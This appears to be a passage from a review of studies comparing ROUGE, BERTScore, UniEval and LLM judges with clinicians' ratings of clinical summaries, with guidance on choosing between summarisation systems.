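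Ernst and colleagues sorted the summaries into groups with similar ratings on one quality, calculated the correlation for the other quality within each group, and averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight. An evaluator who has clinicians' ratings of both content and readability can group the summaries by content and check whether ROUGE still correlates with readability within each group. If the correlation is 0.40 overall but averages 0.05 within the groups, the overall correlation comes mostly from differences in content.

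## What studies of agreement with clinicians found

Published correlations between ROUGE and human judgements of clinical text range from about 0.2 to 0.8, but almost none concern readability. Raters instead timed their corrections, counted facts, gave overall marks or chose between two summaries. Moen and colleagues' Finnish studies found high correlations, but these also concern content and cover only extractive methods. All but one of the agreement studies below predate 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

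### Time spent correcting a note

A generated note saves a doctor work only if it needs little correction, so one practical test is post-editing time, the time a clinician takes to read and correct a note. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), five general practitioners (GPs) worked through 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. They listened to each recording and took notes, then corrected five versions of the consultation note in an editor that recorded the time. Four versions came from a pool of ten BART models trained on real notes. The consulting doctor had written the fifth, but the GPs were not told this. They also listed every incorrect statement and omission in each version. The work took each GP about 30 hours.

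GPs took an average of 97 seconds to correct the doctor's note and 136 seconds to correct a generated one. Editing time depended mostly on the number of incorrect statements and omissions. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.83, so their rankings share about 69% of their variation. Readability may explain some of the rest, because a confusing note should take longer to read, and so may the GPs' different habits.

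The researchers then compared editing time with 18 automatic metrics, using three kinds of reference. In the table, a positive correlation means that notes closer to the reference took less time to correct.

| Metric | Doctor's original note as reference | GP's corrected version as reference | GP's own notes as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
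| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Character edit distance | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The number of sentences in a note, which can be counted without a reference, correlated with editing time at 0.41. ROUGE did no better, at 0.38, when the doctor's original note was the reference. Even that figure may be too high, because the doctor's note was also one of the five candidates. If the calculation included it, it scored a perfect 1.00 against itself, and it was usually among the quicker notes to correct.

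Character edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. It did better than ROUGE with every reference, although it does not measure meaning. For example, turning "no fever" into "fever" takes only three deletions, counting the space. The researchers suggest that it did well because editing time also measures the work of turning one text into another. Longer notes also tend to have higher edit counts, and they take longer to correct anyway.

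### References edited from machine drafts

ROUGE-L's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.65 when the reference was the GP's corrected version of the same note. Suppose a draft reads "Chest pain for 3 days. No fever." and the GP adds "Worse on exertion." All seven words of the draft appear in the ten-word corrected note, so ROUGE-1 is 14/17, or 0.82. If the reference were instead the consulting doctor's own note, it might read "3/7 hx CP, exertional, afebrile", where "3/7" means three days. The draft would lack the same fact, but if the software splits "3/7" into two words, only the "3" matches and ROUGE-1 is 2/13, or 0.15.

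A draft scored against its own corrected version loses points only where the GP changed it. If the GP changes nothing, the draft gets a perfect score and the GP will usually have finished quickly, so much of the 0.65 comes from the scoring method itself. Such a score also can't replace the clinician's work, because the reference doesn't exist until a clinician has edited the draft.

Hospitals that use AI to draft notes will accumulate drafts corrected by clinicians. Using these as references for testing other systems would favour the system that wrote the drafts, because its phrasing remains wherever the clinician didn't change it. Another system that reported the same facts in different words would score lower.

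The GPs' own notes gave the lowest correlations. They were lists of the main points, and sometimes contained more than a consultation note normally would. This comparison also used each GP's editing times separately. For the doctor's original note, the researchers averaged the times of all five GPs, which removes some of the random variation.

### Counts of correct facts

Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, compared ROUGE with counts of facts. Three trained annotators split each summary and its reference into short statements, such as "back pain stopped 8 days ago". They then compared the two lists, checking the source when needed. The paper describes the annotators as having a medical background, so they may not have been practising clinicians.

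Factual precision = correct facts / facts in the candidate

Factual recall = correct facts / facts in the reference

If the reference has ten facts and the candidate has eight, of which six are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the factual F1 is 0.67. The study covered seven collections of summaries but calculated factual F1 for only three: MTS-Dialog (short sections of visit notes), MEDIQA-RRS (radiology impressions) and Consult-Facts (full consultation notes). The last three columns give ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with factual F1.

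| Collection | Summaries | Average words, candidate / reference | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-Dialog | 400 | 15 / 36 | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| MEDIQA-RRS | 182 | 18 / 28 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Consult-Facts | 54 | 203 / 214 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

In the first two collections, the candidates were much shorter than the references, so their main fault was omission, which lowers recall but not precision. ROUGE-1 recall also fell closely in line with the rate of omitted facts, with correlations of −0.60, −0.74 and −0.84 in the three collections. For invented facts, the correlations were only 0.02, −0.22 and −0.39. ROUGE-1 recall therefore indicated fairly well whether a summary was complete, but poorly whether everything in it was true.

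The highest ROUGE-1 correlation is the 0.79 for Consult-Facts, and chance probably doesn't explain it. A rough 95% confidence interval for 54 summaries is 0.66 to 0.87, entirely above the interval for MTS-Dialog (0.46 to 0.60). Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that the references partly explain the high correlation, because people had prepared them from drafts by summarisation models, which makes shared wording more likely.

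Drafted references can't be the whole explanation. The other four collections, with more than 9,000 summaries of separate note sections, come from the same source and have references prepared the same way. For these, annotators marked wrong and omitted phrases, and the researchers divided the counts by the length of the text. ROUGE-1 F1 correlated only weakly with invented phrases (−0.11 to −0.37) and omitted ones (−0.18 to −0.25). ROUGE tracks factual F1 more easily because factual F1 also depends on how much of the reference the candidate covers.

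### Overall marks for PET impressions

In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023) had four models write impressions for 200 reports on positron emission tomography (PET), a type of scan often used in cancer care. One nuclear medicine physician scored the impressions' overall quality from 1 to 5, without relying on a list of reference facts. The models ranged from a pointer-generator network to PEGASUS, a 2019 summarisation model, and the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of quality. The reference was the impression that the reporting physician had originally dictated.

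| Metric | Spearman correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 |
| BARTScore | 0.47 |
| BARTScore trained on PET reports | 0.57 |
| A second physician, 20 reports | 0.65 |

Training BARTScore on the hospital's own PET reports raised its correlation with clinicians' judgements from 0.47 to 0.57. The metric may have improved partly by learning the hospital's writing style, so it may do less well at other hospitals.

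A correlation of 0.40 should be judged against the highest correlation that the physicians' marks allow. If the two physicians were equally reliable, the reliability of one physician's marks was about 0.65, and even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.81, the square root of 0.65. Dividing by this limit raises ROUGE-L's estimated correlation from 0.40 to 0.49 and the PET-trained metric's to 0.70. The correction is rough because the second physician scored only 20 reports.

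The researchers also tested measures of copying. The correlation with quality was 0.08 for coverage, 0.28 for density and 0.29 for the share of three-word runs that were new. Density normally falls as new wording increases, so the published figures probably give the strength of each correlation without its sign. It is therefore unclear whether the physician preferred impressions that copied more or less.

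### Strength of preference

The lowest figures come from *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). Ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 and by medical experts without knowing which was which. Five radiologists read 100 radiology impressions, and five hospital doctors read 100 shortened patient questions and 100 problem lists drawn from progress notes. They rated on a five-point scale which summary in each pair was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information.

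ROUGE-L had correlations of 0.22 with completeness, 0.16 with correctness and 0.19 with conciseness. A positive figure means that physicians had weaker preferences between two summaries when the summaries were more alike, so these are not ordinary correlations with quality. The expert's summary was the reference, so ROUGE-L measured how similar the two summaries were, while the physicians judged which one was better. Identical summaries would have a perfect ROUGE score and a preference of zero. The researchers therefore correlated ROUGE with the size of each preference, ignoring its direction, and reversed the sign.

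In this invented example, +2 means that the physician strongly preferred GPT-4's summary and −2 that the physician strongly preferred the expert's.

| Patient | ROUGE-L | Preference | Size of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | +1 | 1 |
| C | 0.50 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0.20 | +2 | 2 |
| E | 0.20 | −2 | 2 |

In this example, the study's method gives ROUGE-L a perfect Spearman correlation of 1 with the physicians' judgements. But its correlation with the preferences themselves is 0, because GPT-4's best summary (D) and its worst (E) have the same ROUGE-L score. Even a perfect result from this method would therefore not help anyone choose the better summary. In the actual study, physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the expert's in 19%, so a low ROUGE-L score often did not indicate a poor summary.

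The October 2023 preprint *Clinical Text Summarization* suggests that where human evaluation isn't feasible, word-overlap metrics are better for measuring completeness, and metrics based on meaning or medical concepts for measuring correctness. The differences between the metrics are too small to support much of a rule. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists correlations with correctness of 0.18 for BERTScore and 0.16 for ROUGE-L. Its table labels these only as correlations with correctness, so a reader who doesn't know about the unusual method could easily misinterpret them.

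### Average scores in the BioASQ contest

In *Classification Betters Regression in Query-based Multi-document Summarisation Techniques for Question Answering*, Mollá and Jones (2019) compared ROUGE with the average of four scores that experts gave to entries in the BioASQ contest, which summarise research articles. They did not compare ROUGE with readability alone, although the experts scored it separately.

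Mollá and Jones used every entry from the first six contests that had human scores, divided into 28 batches. Each entry is one system's answers to a batch of questions, so the correlations are at system level. Because some batches have harder questions than others, they also calculated a version of Kendall's τ that compares entries only within the same batch.

| ROUGE-2 | Spearman, all entries | Kendall, within batches |
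|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Recall | 0.24 | −0.01 |

In BioASQ, ROUGE recall was almost useless for ranking systems within a batch, but on the short clinical summaries in MTS-Dialog it was far better than precision. The likely reason is that the BioASQ systems included too much text and the MTS-Dialog systems too little. A BioASQ system can raise its recall by copying more sentences from the articles, but the experts mark it down for irrelevant and repeated text. The MTS-Dialog summaries were less than half as long as their references, so longer summaries were usually better. Evaluators can compare the average lengths of candidates and references before deciding whether to report recall or precision, or they can report both.

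Copying may also have improved ROUGE's performance in this contest. Mollá and Jones observe that many source sentences score very highly against the reference answers, which suggests that the experts who wrote those answers tended to copy from the articles.

### Dental reports and coherence

Of these studies, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to assessing readability. It tested a program that writes reports from three-dimensional X-ray scans of the jaws and teeth. The program describes images rather than summarising text, but its reports have the same findings and impression sections as other radiology reports. Radiologists at three levels of experience also wrote reports, both from scratch and by editing the program's drafts.

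Four clinicians from different dental specialties each assessed the reports for 25 scans, scoring coherence from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The Spearman correlations between their coherence scores and the word-overlap metrics (ROUGE-L and several versions of BLEU) were −0.44 to −0.50. Because lower scores are better, this means that reports closer to the reference tended to be rated more coherent.

A coherence score of 1 requires "the correct format, clear logic, and concise phrasing", while 4 means that the report is "completely unreadable". The scale therefore combines readability with other qualities, including format. Because the researchers had standardised the format of the reference reports, a report that departed from the usual layout and stock phrases could score worse on both coherence and word overlap, even if a dentist found it easy to follow.

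The metrics correlated about equally well with the clinicians' other scores: −0.43 to −0.45 for factual consistency, −0.45 to −0.48 for medical safety and −0.48 to −0.49 for clinical use. ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence did not stand out, so ROUGE-L may not measure coherence in its own right. Reports that scored well on one of the four qualities probably scored well on the others. Grouping the reports by factual consistency, as in the previous section, would test this.

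Differences between the writers probably also account for some of the agreement. Novice radiologists' reports had an average ROUGE-L of 0.28, compared with 0.54 for senior radiologists' reports, and the seniors also had the best quality scores. A metric that only separated novices' reports from seniors' would still correlate moderately with quality scores across this mix of writers. Wu and colleagues call the metrics useful proxies for preference and completeness, but describe the metrics' correlation with clinicians' quality scores as relatively weak.

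### The results compared

The table gives one ROUGE result for each comparison, with signs reversed where needed so that a positive figure means agreement. The three fact-count correlations are Pearson's and the rest are Spearman's.

| Text | Raters | What they judged | Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock consultation notes, doctor's note as reference (2022) | Five GPs | Editing time | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.38 |
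| The same notes, corrected version as reference (2022) | Five GPs | Editing time | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.65 |
| Short sections of visit notes (2023) | Annotators with a medical background | Factual F1 | ROUGE-1 recall | 0.53 |
| Radiology impressions (2023) | Annotators with a medical background | Factual F1 | ROUGE-1 recall | 0.57 |
| Full consultation notes, references from machine drafts (2023) | Annotators with a medical background | Factual F1 | ROUGE-1 recall | 0.79 |
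| PET impressions (2023) | One physician | Overall quality | ROUGE-L | 0.40 |
| Radiology impressions, patient questions and problem lists (2023) | Ten physicians | Size of preference for completeness, correctness or conciseness | ROUGE-L | 0.16–0.22 |
| Answers from research articles (2019) | BioASQ experts | Average of four scores, including readability | ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.68 |
| Dental scan reports (2026) | Four clinicians | Coherence, including format and concision | ROUGE-L and BLEU | 0.44–0.50 |

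### Why the correlations differ

The clearest evidence on how the choice of reference affects ROUGE comes from the mock consultations, where the candidate summaries and the GPs stayed the same. Changing only the reference moved ROUGE-L's correlation with editing time from 0.29 to 0.65, a wider range than the gap between most of the studies in the table.

For the same notes, the correlation also depended on which quality was judged. When the researchers averaged ROUGE-L over all three references, its correlation was 0.54 with editing time and 0.66 with the number of incorrect statements and omissions. They think random variation and differences in the GPs' styles affect editing time more. If so, ROUGE would probably agree even less with ratings of readability, where style matters more and clinicians often disagree.

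Comparison with fact counts especially favours ROUGE because both measures use the same reference summary. If a candidate summary omits a fact that is in the reference, its fact count falls, and so does its ROUGE score because the matching words are missing. A physician giving an overall mark can ignore the omission if the fact was unimportant, and can also credit a useful fact that the reference lacks.

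The mix of systems matters for the reasons given in the previous section. The PET study deliberately included weak and strong models, and the dental study included beginners and experts. Van Veen and colleagues compared only GPT-4 with medical experts, and the physicians judged the two equivalent in 45% of comparisons. This left smaller differences for any metric to detect, and the study's unusual method also affected its results.

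One word choice can change a ROUGE score more in a short text than in a long one. If a candidate and its reference both have 14 words, replacing one matching word with a synonym lowers ROUGE-1 by 1/14, or 0.07. If both have 214 words, the same change lowers it by less than 0.005. In a long note, the effects of many such choices partly cancel out, which may help to explain the high correlation for Consult-Facts. The summaries of patient questions that Van Veen and colleagues tested averaged about 15 tokens (words or parts of words), so a couple of synonyms could change their scores considerably.

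Length alone doesn't ensure agreement. The notes generated from the mock consultations averaged more than 21 sentences, yet ROUGE-L reached only 0.38 when the reference was the doctor's original note. The doctor wrote in clipped phrases and abbreviations, and a consistent difference in style doesn't average out over a longer note.

These explanations overlap, and no study varied all four factors separately. The raters, references and systems all differed between the studies of consultation notes and PET impressions, so the table does not show that ROUGE works better for consultation notes.

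### The shortage of readability ratings

None of these studies correlated ROUGE with clinicians' ratings of how easy a summary was to read. The closest substitute is the dental coherence scores, which four clinicians gave to reports on images. The BioASQ average includes readability, but the other three scores could account for all of the agreement.

Wider searches have found little more evidence. Du and colleagues reviewed 196 studies from 2023 and 2024 that applied generative language models to real patient records. The studies used 35 automatic metrics, but only three studies reported how well a metric agreed with human evaluation. The review's table of correlations contains only the PET results and those of Van Veen and colleagues, neither of which concerns readability. Du and colleagues conclude that no metric correlated strongly with human judgement. In places they write that none correlated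 at all, but their own table includes a correlation of 0.57.

Some of the studies collected opinions about how the text read but did not compare them with ROUGE. In a separate part of the PET study, three physicians scored impressions for "clarity and organization" from 1 to 3, where 3 meant unambiguous, grammatical and well organised. Without knowing who had dictated each impression, they gave their own an average of 2.92 and their colleagues' 2.50. If one physician's impression is less clear to another, a candidate that closely matches it may be less clear as well. A high ROUGE score against that impression would then be a poor guide to readability for anyone except the physician who dictated it.

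In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, GPs complained most often about repetition in the generated notes, with 93 comments, compared with 57 about general omissions. Another 38 comments concerned statements in the wrong order, such as a past heart attack listed outside the medical history, and seven concerned unfamiliar acronyms. The researchers believe that much of the repetition and disorder occurred because the models followed the order of the conversation, in which patients often return to a subject later.

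Repeated text lowers ROUGE precision, but putting a statement in the wrong place does not change ROUGE-1, and an unfamiliar acronym can count as a match if the doctor also used it. The researchers published the GPs' annotations and the metric scores. Others could count the comments on repetition, order and acronyms for each note and test whether ROUGE scores vary with those counts, without further work from clinicians.

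## When ROUGE and clinicians prefer different systems

Three studies published in 2024 and early 2025 each evaluated their systems with both ROUGE and medical experts, who rated readability or fluency among other qualities. In all three, the experts preferred a system that did not have the highest ROUGE score. Readability seems to explain only some of these disagreements. The reference summaries, summary length and missing content also contributed.

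### Emergency handoff notes

When a patient moves to a ward, the emergency team writes a handoff note for the doctors who take over. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* tested a program that drafts these notes at a New York hospital. One language model, RoBERTa, selected important sentences from the emergency notes, and another, Llama 2, used them to write a history, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. The program used fixed rules to copy test results, vital signs and medicines from the record. It mixed copying with rewriting, and the researchers did not test a purely extractive system.

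Three emergency physicians rated the program's note and the original physician's note for each of 50 patients. The best score was 5, which for safety meant no identified risk.

| Measure | Generated notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| SCALE (faithfulness to the source notes) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
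| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The generated notes scored higher than the physicians' notes on every automatic metric, but doctors rated them lower on every measure. The gap in the ratings was widest for readability, where the physicians' notes got the top mark 71% of the time and the generated notes 25%. Only the generated notes had both a ROUGE-1 above 0.4 and a ROUGE-2 above 0.2, which the researchers took as signs that a long summary is close to its reference.

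The references probably explain much of the ROUGE gap. The team spent 200 hours correcting and annotating the hospital's handoff notes, then used the edited notes as both training data for Llama 2 and ROUGE references. Llama 2 had therefore learned the references' style from 1,500 examples, while the original notes kept their authors' shorthand.

Length probably explains less. The physicians' notes were reportedly more concise, which would lower recall. But if they were merely short, their precision should be higher than their recall, and their BERTScore precision (0.796) was lower than their recall (0.827). They seem to have contained material with no close match in the references, such as jargon or facts the physician knew from elsewhere.

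The physicians' preference was partly about content, since the generated notes had more errors. But the gap in completeness was only a quarter of the gap in readability, so these raters most likely did find the generated notes harder to read. The raters were emergency physicians, who are used to the same shorthand. Ward doctors, who have to act on the notes, did not take part and might have found the generated ones easier to read. The raters also agreed less about readability (an intraclass correlation of 0.59) than about completeness, correctness or usefulness.

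Raters rarely judged poor readability to be a serious safety risk. Only one of the 150 ratings of generated notes put a readability problem at the second most serious safety level, compared with 13 for missing information and 11 for faulty logic. No rating reached the most serious level.

### Clinical dialogues

*Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization* (2025) compared five models on conversations between patients and clinicians: a general summarisation model, one fine-tuned on general dialogues, two fine-tuned on anonymised clinical dialogues, and ChatGPT. A fine-tuned model had the highest ROUGE score and ChatGPT had the lowest. But when clinicians compared each summary with one written by a clinician, they ranked ChatGPT first for coherence, consistency, fluency and overall clinical use.

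Wording is a likely cause here too. The top-scoring model may have picked up the references' phrasing, as BART did in *ACI-BENCH*, while ChatGPT used its own. ChatGPT also led on consistency, which concerns content, so its lead on clinical use doesn't come from readability alone. No extractive system appears in the study's abstract, and the conflict seems to be between models that rewrite in different styles. The researchers call their results exploratory, and newer models have since replaced all five.

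### A comparison with an extractive system

*Exploring the potential of ChatGPT in medical dialogue summarization* (Liu, Ju and Wang, 2024) compared one extractive system with two abstractive ones on online consultations in Chinese about children's illnesses. BERTSUM copied sentences from the dialogue, while ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and a fine-tuned BART wrote new text. Three medically trained experts judged the summaries of 100 consultations for readability, coherence and usefulness, and for whether they contained the key result.

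| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Experts' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTSUM, extractive | 0.345 | 0.139 | 0.635 | Very poor on all four qualities |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.554 | 0.404 | 0.783 | Satisfactory only on readability |
| ChatGPT | 0.482 | 0.254 | 0.734 | Good on all four qualities |

The extractive system came last on both ROUGE and the experts' judgements, so ROUGE did not favour copying in this case. The ROUGE scores and the experts' judgements differed on whether BART or ChatGPT was better. Readability doesn't explain the difference, because the experts found BART's summaries readable but objected to their content. One BART summary with a high ROUGE-1 score gave the diagnosis as an upper respiratory infection when the child had diarrhoea.

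Length may explain most of the disagreement. The references averaged 100 words, BART's summaries 60 and ChatGPT's about 200. If the published scores are F1, the number of matching words is roughly the score multiplied by half the combined length of candidate and reference:

BART: 0.554 × (60 + 100) / 2 = 44 words

ChatGPT: 0.482 × (200 + 100) / 2 = 72 words

ChatGPT's recall would then be about 0.72 and BART's 0.44, so ranking the two by recall would have matched the experts' preference. These figures are estimated from average lengths, but they show why an evaluator should look at recall and precision before concluding that ROUGE and clinicians disagree.

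The experts preferred ChatGPT's summaries, but these sometimes listed examinations that had not taken place, and in one case recommended a rehydration solution that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The experts considered this advice medically sound, but a record of a consultation should include only the advice that was given.

### Cases from 2026

In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated only one system, so the study can't show whether their ranking of systems would differ from ROUGE's. They gave the system 3.75 out of 5 for readability, 3.93 for conciseness and 3.13 for overall quality on ten cases, knowing that AI had written the summaries. None of the systems in the study was extractive.

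The study shows how a system can gain ROUGE points without covering much more medical content. The researchers revised the program's prompt in rounds, using eight types of automatic score, including ROUGE, to decide whether to keep each revision. ROUGE-2 rose from 0.132 to 0.288, while MEDCON, which measures shared medical concepts, barely changed (0.303 to 0.304). Most of the ROUGE gain probably came from wording and format. The final version also scored higher than a fine-tuned model on ROUGE-1 (0.528 against 0.477), but lower on MEDCON (0.304 against 0.368) and on AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency (0.308 against 0.444). If the surgeons had rated both models, their ratings would have shown which scores to trust.

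The surgeons' ratings were not entirely reliable either. They gave 35 scores of 1 or 2 for correctness, and in 26 of these they seemed to think the program had miscounted the days since surgery. A later check of the ten cases found no such errors in the program's summaries but four in the physicians' notes. The surgeons saw both texts and apparently assumed that the physician's was right. Clinicians who see the reference may therefore penalise a summary for differing from it, much as ROUGE does.

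In the BioASQ summarisation contest that Nentidis and colleagues describe, a large language model, not clinicians, judged the summaries. The English entry from the team ixa-sum had a ROUGE-1 of 0.44 and a completeness score of 0.83, while NLP4Health's had 0.38 and 0.94. The judging model gave both 0.70 for fluency. Ixa-sum trained its system with reinforcement learning, which contest teams used to raise scores for wording and factual consistency. This training may have helped its ROUGE score more than its coverage of the case.

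Automatic scores and LLM judges sometimes agree. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, tested three current language models on notes from consultations. GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode came first on an average of seven automatic metrics, including ROUGE, and with two LLM judges. However, the judges had access to the reference notes, and Faisal warns that they may have scored notes higher for similar phrasing. No clinicians rated the notes, so it is unknown whether they would have chosen the same system.

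### When a ROUGE gap can settle a choice

ROUGE is most useful for choosing between systems that work the same way, when the references suit them equally and the difference in scores is large. The clearest case is two extractive programs that select from the same notes. Even then, ROUGE can only show which program has weaker content, so someone still has to check that the extracts are in a sensible order.

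Large gaps in ROUGE can also reveal failures in generative models. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, fine-tuning more than doubled ROUGE-1, and the original model had produced obviously irrelevant text. Small gaps are much harder to interpret. *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats two models 0.0014 apart on ROUGE-1 as equal. But it also takes a lead of 0.0031 on ROUGE-L as a sign of "structural coherence", although ROUGE-L doesn't measure coherence and the gap is too small to mean much.

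| Systems compared | What the ROUGE gap can decide | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Two extractive programs, large gap | Which one has weaker content | Read a sample for order and missing context |
| Two language models with the same prompt and similar lengths, large gap | Probably which one has weaker content | Check the facts in a sample |
| A fine-tuned model and a prompted one | Very little, because only one has learned the references' style | Add example summaries to the prompt and score again |
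| An extractive program and a language model | Nothing by itself | Compare facts, then ask clinicians about readability |
| Any two systems with a gap smaller than its margin of error | Nothing | Choose by facts, readability and cost |

A hospital might have an extractive program that scores 0.27 on ROUGE-1 and a language model that scores 0.25. The evaluator can start with checks that don't need clinicians, such as comparing the systems' recall, precision and average summary length. The evaluator can also score both systems against a reworded version of the references. If the language model then scores higher, the original gap depended on wording and should not influence the choice.

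The next step is to count missing, incorrect and unsupported facts in a sample of summaries by checking them against the source notes. The hospital should rule out any system with too many serious errors, however well it reads. This check has to come before the readability test because a fluent summary can be wrong, as BART's summary of the child with diarrhoea was.

If both systems pass, clinicians can read pairs of summaries without knowing which system wrote each one and choose the one that is easier to follow. Suppose they compare 40 pairs, each about a different patient, and choose the language model's summary in 28 (70%). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 84%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If they chose it in 14 of 20 pairs, also 70%, the interval would start at about 50% and the hospital would need more pairs.

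If the clinicians prefer the language model's summaries and those summaries are at least as accurate, the extractive program's 0.02 lead on ROUGE is no reason to choose it. If the clinicians have no clear preference, the hospital might still choose the extractive program because doctors can trace each sentence to its source.

### BERTScore and UniEval

On the handoff notes and the Chinese consultations, BERTScore ranked the systems in the same order as ROUGE, so its ranking differed from the experts' in the same way. This happened even though BERTScore compares words by meaning and can match synonyms that ROUGE misses. In the correlation studies in the previous section, its advantage over ROUGE was usually small.

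Differences in BERTScore are also hard to interpret. On the German texts in BioASQ 2026, the two leading teams had BERTScores of 0.86 and 0.82, but the LLM judge gave them 0.83 and 0.46 for completeness. On the English texts, the BERTScores were 0.88 and 0.87, and the team with 0.87 had the better completeness score.

UniEval is a language model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a paragraph is fluent. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no". In *Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization*, UniEval and the clinicians both ranked ChatGPT first, and the researchers report that UniEval's scores correlated well with human ratings.

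That makes UniEval more promising than BERTScore for comparing whole systems, but the evidence comes from one small comparison. Its scores for separate qualities were quite different from the clinicians'. UniEval gave ChatGPT 0.957 for coherence and 0.758 for consistency, while clinicians gave it 0.573 and 0.908. The two scales may not be equivalent, but someone relying on UniEval would have thought ChatGPT was weaker on consistency than coherence, when clinicians judged the opposite. The published overall UniEval score, 0.989, is higher than all four of its component scores, so it can't be their average.

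### LLM judges and the PDSQI-9

An LLM judge can apply the same written criteria as a clinician. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the preprint of a 2025 study, Croxford and colleagues had language models score summaries of patients' notes with the PDSQI-9, the nine-item instrument described earlier. They used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing, and tried different prompts, further training and groups of models working together.

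The review *Artificial Authority* reports that GPT-o3-mini, used as a judge, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports that adding the judge to the panel, or replacing a physician with it, did not significantly change the instrument's reliability.

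These results don't establish that the judge can rate readability. The confidence interval is narrow for 40 summaries, so the researchers probably pooled the scores for all nine items. If they did, some of the agreement could come from items that nearly always score high or nearly always score low. The median difference between the judge's and clinicians' scores was zero, but this is also weak evidence that the judge can rate "Comprehensible", the item closest to readability. The median for that item was 5 in the PDSQI-9's original validation, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would also have had a median difference of zero.

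The evidence for LLM judges is stronger when they check content. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten language models voted on whether summaries contained particular facts, and the researchers compared the result with the majority vote of seven physicians. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 for the models and 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlapped, but the models were statistically no worse than one physician. The same was true of a cheaper group of three models.

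*MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, compared ratings from a group of LLM judges with those from 20 clinicians, some of whom rated consultation notes. It averaged three ratings before measuring agreement, so the result can't show how well the judges assessed any single quality.

### Known biases of LLM judges

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, although agreement varied considerably between tasks. They warn that a judge may favour the first answer it reads, longer answers, fluent text with weak reasoning, or text from related models. The usual remedies are to vary the order, hide the source, control the length and combine repeated judgements. Only eight of the studies used calibration, which includes swapping the order and testing for a preference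 for length.

LLM judges differ in how they respond to summary length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of general articles and chose the longer one in about 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of the longer summaries may have been better because they included more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated useful detail from padding and found that Claude and GPT-4o penalised padding but rewarded completeness, while three other models favoured length regardless of content.

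A bias towards machine-written text would matter most when generated summaries are compared with doctors' own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites research from the same year suggesting that clinical LLM judges may favour AI-generated answers over human ones, partly because of their length and style. A judge with this bias could have scored the generated handoff notes higher, as ROUGE did, and nobody would have noticed that physicians found them harder to read.

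LLM judges can also fail to distinguish between systems. In BioASQ 2026, the leading teams' fluency scores were all between 0.68 and 0.71 in every language, too close to show which system was most readable. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026) notes in its introduction that judges' agreement with experts may depend on the task, model, prompt and criteria. A hospital should therefore test the exact judge and prompt it plans to use against its own clinicians' readability ratings, separately from their content ratings.

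### Current guidance

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American association of health systems and technology companies, has published a *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for programs that summarise a hospital stay at discharge. The framework lists ROUGE as "Acknowledge but do not recommend" because modern systems write abstractive summaries rather than extractive ones. It treats BERTScore as optional because the score is hard to interpret for a single summary but may help to compare language models.

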